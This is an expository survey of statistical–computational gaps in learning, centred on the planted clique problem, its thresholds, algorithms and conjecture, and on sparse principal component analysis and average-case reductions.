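# Statistical–computational gaps in learning problems, and whether human-level cognition could lie in one

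## Enough data and enough time are different requirements

A statistical–computational gap is a range of data sizes or signal strengths in which unlimited search can find the answer but no known fast algorithm can. Statisticians have traditionally asked how many observations any method would need to answer a question reliably. Computer scientists have asked how many steps a machine needs once it has the input. There was little reason to consider these questions together when problems had few unknowns and plentiful observations. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, trace problems with thousands of unknowns, whose number grows along with the data, to technologies such as genome sequencing and remote sensing. In such problems, having enough data may not mean that a known algorithm can find the answer in a reasonable time.

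Learning can fail because the information is missing or because extracting it takes too long. John Langford's thesis, *Quantitatively Tight Sample Complexity Bounds*, gives radioactive decay as an example of missing information. Nothing observable beforehand determines when a nucleus will decay, so a faster computer would not help. With a message encrypted using a short key, the obstacle is time. Enough ciphertext determines the key, because only one key turns it into sensible prose, but trying the keys one by one could take longer than the age of the universe.

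### Why a little data can suffice

Suppose that one of H candidate rules is the true one, and that each example is an input together with the true rule's yes-or-no answer. A wrong rule that errs on a share ε of inputs passes one random example with probability 1 − ε, and passes m independent examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any of the wrong rules passes them all is therefore at most H·e^(−εm). To push that chance below δ, it is enough to have

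m ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, H. Each informative example eliminates a fixed fraction of the remaining rules, so doubling H adds about one example. If the inputs carry no hint about the rule, at least log₂ H yes-or-no answers are needed to tell all H rules apart, because m answers can form only 2^m patterns. But testing every candidate takes time proportional to H.

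As a learning problem grows, the time needed for exhaustive search can increase much faster than the number of observations needed. Suppose 1,000 switches are each set on or off at random, a lamp lights when at least two of three particular switches are on, and the task is to identify those three. There are 166,167,000 possible trios, and log₂ of that is about 27.3, so no method can guarantee success with fewer than 28 observations. Any wrong trio mispredicts the lamp at least a quarter of the time, and after 50 observations the chance that some wrong trio still fits is about 0.2%. Searching through the trios takes some 300 million checks, which a computer can do in seconds. If the lamp instead follows the majority of 15 switches, the lower limit rises only to 110 observations, but the number of candidate sets grows to roughly 7 × 10³², far too many to search.

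The deciding switches can also be found without trying every combination. When there are three, each agrees with the lamp three-quarters of the time, while every other switch agrees half the time. Counting agreements over 400 observations identifies the right three with better than 99% probability and takes 400,000 comparisons. With 15 deciding switches, the agreement drops to about 60%, and about 2,100 observations are enough. The computation needed to try every candidate is therefore only an upper bound on what the problem requires. For majority rules like this one, the shortcut needs only a constant multiple of the minimum data even as the numbers grow, provided the deciding switches number no more than about the square root of the total, so there is no significant gap. Gaps appear in problems where every known shortcut needs far more data than the minimum.

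Counting candidate rules doesn't work when there are infinitely many. Anselm Blumer and three colleagues solved this problem in 1989 with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. They proved that this number governs how many examples are needed to learn. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, point out that the proof does not account for running time. The method behind it picks a rule that fits the data, and the naive way to find one is again to try every rule.

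### Thresholds and the regime between them

An algorithm is conventionally called fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n. Even n¹⁰⁰ qualifies, but in practice the convention separates usable algorithms from hopeless ones fairly well. Quasi-polynomial time is longer, because the exponent itself grows slowly, like a power of log n. For n = 1,000, a polynomial algorithm that takes n³ steps finishes in a second on a machine that performs a billion steps per second. A quasi-polynomial one that takes n^(log₂ n) steps needs about 10³⁰ steps, which would take some thirty trillion years. An exponential one that takes 2ⁿ steps would need about 10³⁰¹.

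The statistical threshold of a problem is the least data or signal at which some procedure, however slow, can succeed. The computational threshold is the least at which a known polynomial-time algorithm succeeds. The hard regime lies between the two. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) uses planted clique, the search for a fully connected group hidden in a random network, as the standard example. In a network of n nodes, the smallest group that can be found at all has about 2 log₂ n members, while known fast methods need a group of about √n. For a million nodes, those sizes are about 40 and 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

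Mathematicians can prove where the statistical threshold lies by showing that exhaustive search succeeds above it and that no estimator works below it. The computational threshold is less settled because it depends partly on the best algorithms known, and a better algorithm would move it. Wein's survey is mostly about whether such an algorithm is worth looking for.

Most of the problems in this literature are planted problems, in which a structure is hidden in otherwise random data. The statistician knows exactly how the data arose, except for where the structure is, so the difficulty does not come from ignorance of the model. Detection is the task of deciding whether a hidden structure is present, and it succeeds when the chances of a false alarm and of a miss both shrink to zero as n grows. Recovery is the task of finding the structure. The two tasks can have different thresholds. If the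 hidden group is merely denser than its surroundings, counting all the links in the network may reveal that the group exists even when no known fast method can identify its members.

### Why NP-hardness does not settle the matter

Computer scientists have a theory of problems that seem to require search. NP is the class of problems for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution, and P is the class of problems that a fast algorithm can solve. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, in which case no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm.

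That conclusion concerns the worst case. It means that every fast algorithm fails on some inputs, but those inputs may be contrived and almost never arise by chance. Finding the largest clique in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, yet fast algorithms can find a planted clique when it is big enough, as Wein notes. Kireeva and Bandeira (2025) argue more generally in *Average-case complexity in statistical inference* that worst-case predictions are often too pessimistic for typical inputs. Statistical problems therefore need a theory of average-case hardness, meaning difficulty on typical random inputs. Nobody knows how to derive this hardness for the standard planted problems from the assumption that P ≠ NP.

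An unconditional proof that no fast algorithm works in the hard regime is even further off, because it would also prove that P ≠ NP. A fast algorithm can check whether a proposed group of vertices is fully connected, or whether a proposed rule fits the sample. If P = NP, a fast algorithm could also find such a group or rule whenever exhaustive search could, and there would be no hard regime. But proving that P ≠ NP would not prove that the hard regime exists, because every planted problem of interest could still be easy on typical inputs.

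P versus NP is still open. In November 2026, *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow, 2026) listed it among the problems that AI had not solved. Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. Complexity theorists had regarded this counterpart as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s, as Aaronson (2026) recalls in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. VP ≠ VNP concerns circuits built from additions and multiplications, and proving it does not change what is known about the hardness of planted problems.

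### When more data helps and when it does not

When a fast algorithm fails on a small dataset where exhaustive search would succeed, the problem may have a statistical–computational gap, in which case more data would make it computationally easy, or it may be hard to learn from any amount of data. The small dataset alone doesn't show which is true.

Cryptography supplies the clearest cases of outright hardness. A pseudorandom function is a rule with a short secret seed whose answers no fast procedure can tell from coin tosses. If the seed has n bits, there are 2ⁿ candidate rules, and by the counting argument roughly n examples single out the right one. But a fast learner gains nothing from any number of examples it could read, since any success at predicting the next answer would distinguish the rule from coin tosses. A complete table of answers would be enough, but it has exponentially many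 entries. Blanc and colleagues observe that a gap is in one respect more delicate to establish than outright hardness, because it requires both a proof that fast learners fail on smaller samples and a fast learner that succeeds once the sample is large enough.

Researchers suspected gaps in ordinary learning problems well before they could prove any. *Computational Sample Complexity* (Decatur, Goldreich and Ron, 1997) describes one. The unknown rule is true when at least one of k conditions holds, and each condition is a conjunction of some of n features or their negations. About k·n examples determine such a rule, but finding a rule of this form that fits the data is NP-hard. The usual fast method uses a larger family of rules that is easier to search, but it needs about n^k examples. With 100 features and three conditions, that is a million examples instead of 300, again ignoring constants.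 Nobody had shown that a fast learner needs the extra examples. The NP-hardness does not prove it, because a learner may output a rule of some other form.

Decatur and colleagues built a learning problem with a gap that is provable, though only under a cryptographic assumption. They joined a pseudorandom function to a second component that reveals the function's seed in small pieces, thinly spread over the examples. Servedio (1998), in *Computational sample complexity and attribute-efficient learning*, achieved a wider gap with much simpler rules. Each rule has a secret key. Most examples are blank, but a useful example contains the whole key in encrypted form, plus one unencrypted bit of a redundant encoding of the key. A learner with unlimited time can decrypt the key from a single useful example and so knows the rule completely. A fast learner cannot decrypt it and has to collect the unencrypted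 bits one at a time, so it needs almost n examples where the unlimited learner needs a constant number. The redundancy ensures that a fast learner cannot avoid this by predicting well without learning the key. Good predictions would supply most of the encoded bits, and standard error correction would turn those into most of the key, which would break the encryption.

Blanc and colleagues used the same construction but replaced the cipher with an NP-hard puzzle. Each useful example contains a logical formula, and its label gives one bit of an encoded solution to that formula. A learner with unlimited time can solve the formula after one useful example. A fast learner can instead collect about n examples and recover the solution from their labels. If NP-hard problems have no fast algorithm, even a randomised one, then no fast learner can succeed with only on the order of log n examples. This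 was the first gap of any kind to be based on NP-hardness. It does not contradict what Wein says about planted problems, because the examples here are designed to contain the puzzle, and a random network contains no such puzzle.

They also gave a sharper version, in which a learner needs exponential time even with a small constant fraction of n examples. That version assumed the exponential time hypothesis, that solving such formulas takes time exponential in the number of variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) describes how OpenAI and then Anthropic proved the hypothesis false in October 2026. The new algorithm is still very slow, with an exponent only slightly smaller than the number of variables, so the version resting on NP-hardness survives. Many results of intermediate strength could also hold. If solving the formulas takes time 2^(n^c) for some fixed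 c above zero, even with randomised algorithms, then the same theorem implies that on the order of n^c examples are too few for any fast learner. The refutation does not come close to excluding that assumption.

The easier of these results came first. In the 1984 paper that founded the modern theory of learning, Leslie Valiant noted that cryptography implies that some rules are unlearnable, and he later worked out concrete cases with Michael Kearns. Blumer and his colleagues ended their 1989 paper by asking whether sample size and computing effort might trade against each other. Eight years later, Decatur, Goldreich and Ron gave the first affirmative answer. They introduced the term "computational sample complexity" for the number of examples sufficient for learning in polynomial time. Servedio followed in 1998. The work stayed mostly within learning theory until 2013, when Amit Daniely,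 Nati Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013) established a gap for a natural problem without using cryptography: learning a weighted vote over inputs with only three non-zero entries. The same year, Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet showed the trade-off in sparse principal component analysis, a method that statisticians use. Many statisticians then took up the subject, and in 2026 Maleki and colleagues put it first among the active research areas of their field.

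## Planted clique: a hidden group in a random graph

A graph consists of vertices and edges that join some pairs of them. A clique is a set of vertices in which every pair has an edge, like a group of people who all know one another. An instance of planted clique is made by tossing a fair coin for each pair among n vertices and drawing an edge on heads, then picking k vertices at random and adding every missing edge among them. Recovery here means finding those k vertices, and detection means telling such a graph from one made by coin tosses alone. In the 1990s, Mark Jerrum and Luděk Kučera independently posed the recovery problem, and Michael Saks suggested the detection version.

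Real networks rarely arise this way. Wein notes that the problem became popular largely because of its connections to others. It also has only two parameters, n and k, so both thresholds are fairly easy to work out.

### The statistical threshold

Coin tosses produce some cliques on their own. A set of k vertices contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so it forms a clique by chance with probability 2^(−k(k−1)/2). If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k vertices from n, the expected number of chance cliques of size k is

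E = C(n, k) · 2^(−k(k−1)/2).

Since C(n, k) is at most n^k, which equals 2^(k·log₂ n), the expected number of k-cliques, E, is at most 2^(k(log₂ n − (k−1)/2)). The exponent is negative when k exceeds 2 log₂ n + 1, and E then falls towards zero very quickly. When k is some fixed percentage below 2 log₂ n, E is very large, and a variance calculation shows that the actual number of k-cliques stays close to E.

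Every k-clique in the finished graph is equally likely to be the planted one, because each would account for the same number of edges. If chance has produced many other k-cliques, no method can do better than guessing among them. If it has produced none, an exhaustive search will find the planted clique. Chance almost certainly produces none once k is above about 2 log₂ n, so this is the statistical threshold.

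A random graph of a million vertices contains about 10^192 sets of 40 vertices, the clique size given by 2 log₂ n. Each set is a clique with probability about 10^(−235), so the expected number of chance cliques of 40 is about 2 × 10^(−43). For cliques of 20, the expected number is about 3 × 10^44, and a planted clique of 20 would be hidden among them. The expected number is about 130 for cliques of 33 and only 0.0005 for cliques of 34, and the largest chance clique almost always has 33 vertices. This is below 40 because 2 log₂ n leaves out smaller terms that still matter for a graph this large.

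The search that reaches the threshold goes through all sets of about 2 log₂ n vertices. Whenever a set is a clique, the search adds every vertex connected to all of its members, and it stops when the result is a clique of size k. At least one of the sets lies inside the planted clique. A vertex outside the planted clique is connected to every vertex in that set with probability about 1/n², so the added vertices are very likely to be the remaining members. The running time is quasi-polynomial, at most n raised to a constant times log n. A faster version would build cliques one vertex at a time and drop any set that is not a clique. But a random graph with a million vertices contains about 10^47 cliques of all sizes, and a machine that examined a billion per second would need about 3 × 10^30 years.

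For graphs in general, no known method is much faster than trying every group. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, illustrates this with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. The exponential time hypothesis, since refuted, implied that finding a k-clique in a graph with n vertices takes time n raised to a power proportional to k in the worst case. Fortnow and Gasarch list this lower bound among the results that depended on the hypothesis, and it now lacks support. The planted problem concerns random graphs, and the belief that it is hard never depended on this hypothesis.

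### Fast algorithms

The simplest way to detect a planted clique is to count the edges. In a random graph with n vertices, the count has a standard deviation of about n/√8, or 354,000 for a million vertices. Planting a clique of k vertices adds about k²/4 edges, which is 2,500 for k = 100 and 250,000 for k = 1,000. Because the number of added edges grows as k² and the standard deviation grows as n, the count is a reliable test only when k is well above √n. A million-vertex graph with a planted clique of 100 has more than half of its possible edges about 50.3% of the time, compared with 50% when there is no clique.

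Kučera observed that a large clique can also be found from its members' degrees, meaning the number of edges each has. Among a million vertices, the degrees have a standard deviation of 500. A hidden clique of 100 raises each member's degree by only about 50. A clique of 1,000 raises it by 500, but nearly 160,000 outsiders have degrees that high by chance. Picking the k vertices with the highest degrees recovers the whole clique only if every member has a higher degree than every outsider, and the highest outsider is almost five standard deviations above average. That takes a clique of roughly 9,000. In general, the method needs k to be at least a constant times √(n log n), where the logarithm arises because the increase in degree must outweigh the most extreme of n chance fluctuations.

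*Finding a large hidden clique in a random graph* (Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov, 1998) removed the logarithm by combining the evidence from all the vertices. Its algorithm uses the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each pair of vertices joined by an edge and a 0 for every other pair. An eigenvector of this matrix gives each vertex a score, such that the scores of any vertex's neighbours add up to its own score times a fixed number, the eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue is about n/2 and reflects only the overall density of edges. A large enough clique produces the second largest, which is about k/2, and the corresponding eigenvector gives large scores to the clique's members. The remaining eigenvalues come from randomness and do not exceed about √n.

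If k is at least 10√n, the clique's eigenvalue is several times larger than any that randomness produces. The algorithm takes the k vertices with the largest absolute values in the second eigenvector, and at least five-sixths of these are clique members. It then outputs every vertex that has edges to at least three-quarters of the chosen set. Clique members pass this test because they have edges to all the other members. A vertex outside the clique has edges to about half of the chosen members and, at worst, all the wrongly chosen vertices, for a total of no more than about two-thirds of the set.

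With a million vertices, 10√n is 10,000, so this guarantee is no better than the degree method's. It becomes better as n grows, and eigenvectors are also useful for cliques smaller than 10√n. *Finding Hidden Cliques of Size √(N/e) in Nearly Linear Time* (Deshpande and Montanari, 2013) showed that the principal eigenvector is correlated with the clique when k is above √n. When k is below √n, the leading eigenvectors are no more correlated with the clique than a random list of scores, because the clique's contribution disappears among the eigenvalues that come from randomness.

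Methods that don't use eigenvectors reach the same scale. *Finding Hidden Cliques in Linear Time with High Probability* (Dekel, Gurel-Gurevich and Peres, 2010) gives an algorithm that repeatedly discards vertices so that the clique makes up a larger share of the remaining vertices after each round. It takes time proportional to n², the size of the input, and works for k above about 1.26√n.

### Starting from a few guessed members

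Alon and colleagues also showed how to make the constant in front of √n as small as one likes. Suppose we know two members of the clique. All the other members are common neighbours of these two, but only about a quarter of the outsiders are. In a graph of a million vertices, keeping only the common neighbours leaves about 250,000. The square root of 250,000 is 500, so a clique of 500 stands out in the smaller graph as well as a clique of 1,000 did in the original. In general, knowing s members shrinks the graph by a factor of 2^s and raises the ratio of k to √n by a factor of 2^(s/2).

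Unless someone reveals members of the clique, the algorithm has to guess the seeds. Alon and colleagues tried every set of s vertices, which multiplies the running time by about n^s. Drawing seeds at random is faster. When k is a constant times √n, a random set of s vertices lies inside the clique with probability about n^(−s/2), so about n^(s/2) draws are enough. Adding two seeds halves the smallest clique size the method can find and multiplies the running time by about n.

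For any fixed constant c, this finds cliques of size c√n in polynomial time, but that time can still be impractically long. Finding a clique of 100 among a million vertices takes about seven seeds, and seven random vertices all belong to the clique about once in 10^28 draws. Finding a clique of size n^(1/2−α), for fixed α > 0, requires about 2α log₂ n seeds. The running time is then about n^(α log₂ n), which is quasi-polynomial again.

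### Message passing and the constant 1/√e

The eigenvector method does not use the fact that the clique is a small part of the graph. Deshpande and Montanari used this fact to find smaller cliques without guessing any seeds. Calculating each vertex's probability of being in the clique given all the edges would be ideal but is infeasible, so their algorithm approximates it by message passing. It gives each vertex a score and updates the scores in rounds, adding contributions from the vertices connected to it and subtracting contributions from the rest. A vertex's contribution rises steeply with its score, so the most likely members have the most influence. Before using vertex A's score to update vertex B's, the algorithm removes B's contribution to A, so that B's score does not reinforce itself.

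Let x be the squared ratio between the members' average lead in score and the random spread of the scores. In a large graph, one round changes x to

(k²/n) · e^x.

Starting from x = 0, the first round gives k²/n, which is what degrees alone provide. If k²/n is greater than 1/e, x increases every round until the clique members stand out. If k²/n is smaller than 1/e, x stops growing at a low value. The algorithm therefore succeeds when k is above √(n/e), or about 0.61√n, and fails below it. For a million vertices, the boundary is 607. The algorithm runs in time of order n² log n, and Deshpande and Montanari asked whether √(n/e) might be the limit for all algorithms about that fast.

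### Smaller cliques for more time

*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) gives the best trade-off so far between clique size and running time. Its test labels each pair of vertices +1 if they share an edge and −1 if they do not. It then lays a small pattern of edges, such as a path, over some of the vertices and multiplies the labels of the pairs that the pattern covers. In a random graph these products average zero, but inside the clique every product is +1. The test adds up the products over all positions of all patterns in a family of patterns with v vertices each.

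If the family contains M patterns, the clique contributes about M·k^v to the sum, while chance gives it a standard deviation of about √(M·v!·n^v). Suppose that M grows like c^v·v! for some constant c. The squared ratio of signal to noise is then about

(c·k²/n)^v,

which increases with v as long as k is above √(n/c). A larger family therefore reveals smaller cliques, provided that the sum can still be computed quickly. Trees, which are connected patterns without loops, have c = e. This gives the same boundary as message passing, which specialists already understood to be a way of counting trees.

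Kunisky and Mao extended the count to patterns of treewidth two, which are slightly more complex than trees. For these patterns, c is about 9.07, so the boundary falls to 0.332√n. Using fast matrix multiplication for the count, they reduced the running time from n³ to about n^2.37. They also improved the seed method by counting trees for many sets of seeds in a single matrix multiplication. The table gives running times as powers of n and allows randomized algorithms.

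| k divided by √n | k for n = 1,000,000 | Best earlier exponent | Exponent of Kunisky and Mao |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.607 | 607 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.429 | 429 | 2.50 | 2.04 |
| 0.332 | 332 | 3.00 | 2.37 |
| 0.214 | 214 | 3.50 | 2.79 |
| 0.152 | 152 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| 0.076 | 76 | 5.00 | 4.20 |

The exponent 2.37 comes from the fastest matrix multiplication algorithm known when they wrote. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that 2.25 is enough, listed in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). This lowers the entry for 0.332. If the exponent is really 2, as many expect, then algorithms can find cliques well below √(n/e) in nearly linear time, and the answer to Deshpande and Montanari's question is no.

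In every row of the table, k remains proportional to √n. For small cliques, the exponent is at most about log₂(√n/k) + 1, so each halving of the clique size adds roughly one more factor of n to the running time. A clique of size n^(1/2−α) would require an exponent that grows with log n, so the new algorithms leave the computational threshold at the order of √n. Kunisky and Mao also proved that sums over much richer families of patterns would detect cliques of size n^(1/2−α) if they could be computed efficiently. A simple example is the number of cliques slightly larger than 2 log₂ n. A purely random graph almost never has any, so this count separates the two kinds of graph, but nobody knows how to calculate it in polynomial time.

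### The planted clique conjecture

The conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm does substantially better. *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent* (Hirahara and Shimizu, 2024) formulates it as follows. For any constant α between 0 and 1/2, with k = n^(1/2−α), every randomised polynomial-time algorithm finds a k-clique in the planted graph with probability below 1/2 once n is large enough.

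An algorithm's advantage is how much more often it answers "planted" on planted graphs than on purely random ones. According to the detection version, no polynomial-time algorithm has an advantage of at least 1/3 for every clique size from n^(1/2−α) upwards.

Neither version of the conjecture covers clique sizes just below √n. For example, √n/log n becomes a vanishing fraction of √n as n grows, but it eventually exceeds n^(1/2−α) for every fixed α > 0, so a fast algorithm for finding cliques of that size would not refute the conjecture. The conjecture concerns the limit as n grows, so it also implies nothing definite about a single graph with a million vertices. Most of the evidence for the conjecture consists of proofs that particular kinds of algorithm fail.

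Researchers had used many variants of the conjecture without knowing whether they were equivalent. Hirahara and Shimizu proved that eleven of them are, including the two above. So if some fast algorithm finds a planted clique of size n^(1/2−α) with a probability as small as n^(−c), for a constant c, then another fast algorithm finds one with a probability exponentially close to 1, possibly with a smaller α.

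Shimizu, in a note also called *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent*, explains the two constructions behind the proof. The first improves an algorithm that rarely finds the clique. It adds new vertices to the graph, tosses coins for all their edges and shuffles all the vertices, which produces a somewhat larger planted clique problem with the same clique in it. New coin tosses produce a different graph for each run, which matters because the original graph may be one on which the algorithm always fails. A proposed clique is easy to check, so a single success is enough. The graph has to grow only by a factor of about the logarithm of one over the success probability, and k stays close to the same power of the graph's size. The second construction reduces the chance of error in detection by running the test on many random subsets of the vertices and taking a majority vote.

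If the conjecture is true, the equivalence also makes edge counting nearly optimal among fast detection tests. For k below √n, its advantage is proportional to k²/n. If a fast test improved on this by even a small power of n, a fast algorithm could find planted cliques far below √n, and the conjecture would be false. *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique* (Nagda and Raghavendra, 2025) shows that, under the conjecture, the best possible advantage for a fast test is about 0.28·k²/n, which edge counting achieves. Both results are for a slightly different model, in which each vertex joins the clique independently with probability k/n, so the clique's size varies around k. For cliques of a fixed size between n^(1/3) and √n, Hirahara and Shimizu could not prove a comparably small limit on the advantage.

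The exact size of this advantage matters to people who build on the conjecture. One published version was false because it assumed that no fast algorithm could achieve an advantage of even 1/n, which edge counting does. Hirahara and Shimizu showed how to repair the results that relied on it. For uses such as cryptography, where even a small advantage is harmful, Nagda and Raghavendra constructed other ways of hiding a clique. If the conjecture holds, every fast test has an advantage below any chosen power of 1/n against their constructions.

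One of the eleven variants concerns worst-case graphs and shows more precisely how the conjecture differs from NP-hardness. The Kolmogorov complexity of a graph is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it, and a graph is incompressible if that program is not much shorter than a list of the graph's edges. The planted clique conjecture is equivalent to the claim that every fast algorithm fails to find a large clique in some nearly incompressible graphs that contain one. On arbitrary graphs, finding even a clique much smaller than the largest is NP-hard. The conjecture is a stronger assumption than hardness on arbitrary graphs because it requires hard cases among graphs with no short description, and a graph contrived to defeat an algorithm may have one.

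The equivalence does not extend to proving that a graph has no large clique. Anyone who finds a planted clique can prove it exists by listing its members. Saks asked whether there is any comparable proof that a purely random graph contains no clique of size n^0.49, say, and Alon and colleagues could not devise one for any size well below √n. An algorithm that could certify the absence of such a clique in most random graphs would also detect planted cliques of that size, since it could never certify a graph that contained one. Nobody has shown the converse, so a fast way to find planted cliques might still leave the certification problem unsolved.

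## Sparse principal component analysis and the transfer of hardness between problems

Planted clique is an artificial problem, but if it is hard, then so are several problems that arise in data analysis. The best-studied of these is sparse principal component analysis. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most. Suppose a biologist measures the activity of 10,000 genes in several hundred patients. Each patient is a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions, and the direction along which the points vary most may reflect a process that drives many genes at once. If only 50 genes take part in the process, the direction is sparse: all but 50 of its coordinates are zero. Sparse PCA uses this sparsity to find the direction from fewer patients.

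### The model

The usual mathematical version is the spiked covariance model, which Iain Johnstone and Arthur Lu introduced in 2004. The data are m independent samples of n numbers each. Every sample is the sum of Gaussian noise, independent with variance 1 in each coordinate, and a random multiple of a hidden vector v. This vector has length 1 and only k non-zero coordinates, each equal to 1/√k or −1/√k in the simplest version. The multiple is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance θ, so the samples have variance 1 + θ along v and variance 1 in every perpendicular direction. Recovery means finding the k non-zero coordinates, and detection means distinguishing such samples from pure noise.

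A signal can be strong along v but faint in each coordinate. The k coordinates have variance 1 + θ/k, and any two of them have a covariance of θ/k or −θ/k. For k = 50 and θ = 1, the variance is 1.02 and the covariance is ±0.02, compared with 1 and 0 for pure noise. Estimates from m samples have random errors of about √(2/m) for a variance and 1/√m for a covariance. With 2,500 samples, these errors are 0.028 and 0.02, at least as large as the effects.

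### Four methods and the samples they need

Ordinary PCA takes the leading eigenvector of the n × n matrix of estimated covariances between coordinates. This method has a sharp threshold, as Ding, Kunisky and colleagues (2019) recount in *Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA*. The eigenvector is correlated with v when m is above n/θ², but below that the correlation vanishes as n grows, because the largest eigenvalue then comes from noise. Ordinary PCA does not use sparsity, so its threshold does not depend on k.

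Johnstone and Lu proposed a simpler method, diagonal thresholding, which estimates the variance of each coordinate and keeps the k coordinates with the largest estimates. The excess variance θ/k has to exceed the largest of n random errors, which is of order √(log n / m), so the method needs about k² log n / θ² samples.

Covariance thresholding also uses the pairs. It sets to zero every covariance smaller than a few times 1/√m and takes the leading eigenvector of what remains. Krauthgamer, Nadler and Vilenchik (2013), in *Do semidefinite relaxations solve sparse PCA up to the information limit?*, used an example with θ = 1 and k at most √m/10 to explain why this should work. A true covariance is then at least ten standard errors from zero. With the cut-off at five, only an error of at least five standard errors could remove a true covariance or keep a false one. This margin is wider than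 necessary, because the eigenvector combines about k² entries and can be accurate even if many are wrong. Deshpande and Montanari (2013), in *Sparse PCA via Covariance Thresholding*, proved that a constant times k² log(n/k²)/θ² samples are enough when θ is at most 1 and k² is below n/e. When k is close to √n, the logarithm is a small constant, so the requirement is k²/θ² up to a constant factor. For much smaller k, the advantage over diagonal thresholding is only a constant factor.

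Exhaustive search finds the direction of largest variance within every set of k coordinates. The chance that a fixed wrong direction looks as good as v falls exponentially with mθ², and the logarithm of the number of sets is about k log(n/k), so about k log(n/k)/θ² samples are enough, again for θ up to about 1. *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (Berthet and Rigollet, 2013) gives a nearly matching lower bound on the number of samples any method needs when k is well below √n.

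The table gives the value of each formula for k = 50 and θ = 1, using natural logarithms and ignoring constant factors.

| Method | Samples, times 1/θ² | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | n | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Diagonal thresholding | k² log n | 23,000 | 34,500 |
| Covariance thresholding | k² log(n/k²) | 3,500 | 15,000 |
| Exhaustive search | k log(n/k) | 265 | 495 |

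With 10,000 coordinates, roughly 265 samples suffice in principle, but exhaustive search would have to examine about 3 × 10^135 sets of coordinates. Fast methods need roughly k² = 2,500 samples, or 3,500 with the logarithm. Ordinary PCA starts to work at 10,000 samples, but the guarantees for the thresholding methods include large constant factors, so ordinary PCA could be the best fast choice at this size. With a million coordinates, the advantage of using sparsity is much larger than any likely constant.

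When k is above √n, ordinary PCA needs fewer samples than any other known fast method. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the computational threshold is therefore min(k², n)/θ² samples, and the hard regime runs from about k log(n/k)/θ² samples up to that threshold.

Searching over sparse directions is slow. A more sophisticated method, semidefinite relaxation, instead searches over a larger set of matrices that a computer can optimise over quickly. Arash Amini and Martin Wainwright had shown that this succeeds with about k log n samples, provided that the best matrix corresponds to a single direction, which suggested that the method might close the gap. Krauthgamer and his colleagues then showed that this condition fails when there are fewer than about k² samples, the range in which the method would have been useful.

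Later work has mostly made the fast methods faster. Existing general-purpose solvers for the relaxation take time of order n⁴, or 10^16 steps for 10,000 coordinates. Iakovidis and Pensia (2026), in *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation*, reduced this to order n² for very small k by accepting a somewhat less sparse answer. Their algorithm also handles data whose coordinates differ in variance for reasons unrelated to the sparse component, which can make diagonal thresholding fail. It still needs about k² log n samples.

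### Trading time for samples

Between diagonal thresholding and exhaustive search there is a range of intermediate methods. Ding and colleagues search over small sets of ℓ coordinates, where ℓ can be anything from 1 to k. For each set and each choice of signs, they add up the chosen coordinates with those signs and measure the variance of the sum. If the guess is correct, the variance is larger by a share of ℓθ/k. There are about n^ℓ guesses, so the largest random error is of order √(ℓ log n / m). The true coordinates therefore stand out when m is at least about

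k² log n / (ℓ θ²).

After the search finds ℓ of the coordinates, a second batch of samples shows which others vary with them. The method resembles guessing seeds in planted clique, where a few known members are used to find the rest.

Doubling ℓ halves the number of samples and roughly squares the running time. For n = 10,000, k = 50 and θ = 1, the formula gives 23,000 samples and 10⁴ guesses for ℓ = 1, then 11,500 samples and 10⁸ guesses for ℓ = 2. With ℓ = 5, the method would need only 4,600 samples but about 10¹⁹ guesses. Ding and colleagues also gave evidence, though not a proof, that no algorithm can do substantially better for the time it takes. If so, sparse PCA in its hard regime can require time exponential in a power of n, which is longer than the quasi-polynomial time that is always enough for planted clique.

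### Turning a graph into samples

A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast procedure that converts instances of A into instances of B. A fast algorithm for B would then also solve A quickly, so if A is hard, B is too. Ordinary reductions, like those used to prove NP-hardness, may produce contrived instances of B, but an average-case reduction has to turn random instances of A into instances that look like typical random instances of B. The usual measure of success is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If this distance is small, an algorithm for B works almost as often on the converted instances as on random instances of B.

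Berthet and Rigollet devised such a reduction from planted clique to a version of sparse PCA. It takes a graph of N vertices that may contain a planted clique of K vertices, and it doesn't use the clique's location.

1. Pick m vertices at random to become samples. Pick half of all the vertices, from among the rest, to become coordinates. Keep only the edges between a sample and a coordinate.
2. Add further coordinates until there are n, tossing a coin for each possible edge between a new coordinate and a sample. Then shuffle everything.
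3. For each sample, write +1 for every coordinate it has an edge to and −1 for every other coordinate.
4. For each sample, toss a coin and reverse all its signs on tails.

If the graph has no planted clique, the result is a table of independent coin tosses, with variance 1 in every direction. If it has one, a sample that comes from a clique member has an edge to every coordinate that comes from another member, so its entries in those coordinates are all +1, or all −1 after the reversal. The other samples are still pure noise. In a graph of a million vertices with a clique of 500, about 250 coordinates come from clique members. If 25,000 vertices become samples, about a dozen of them come from the clique, and each of those has the same sign in all 250 coordinates.

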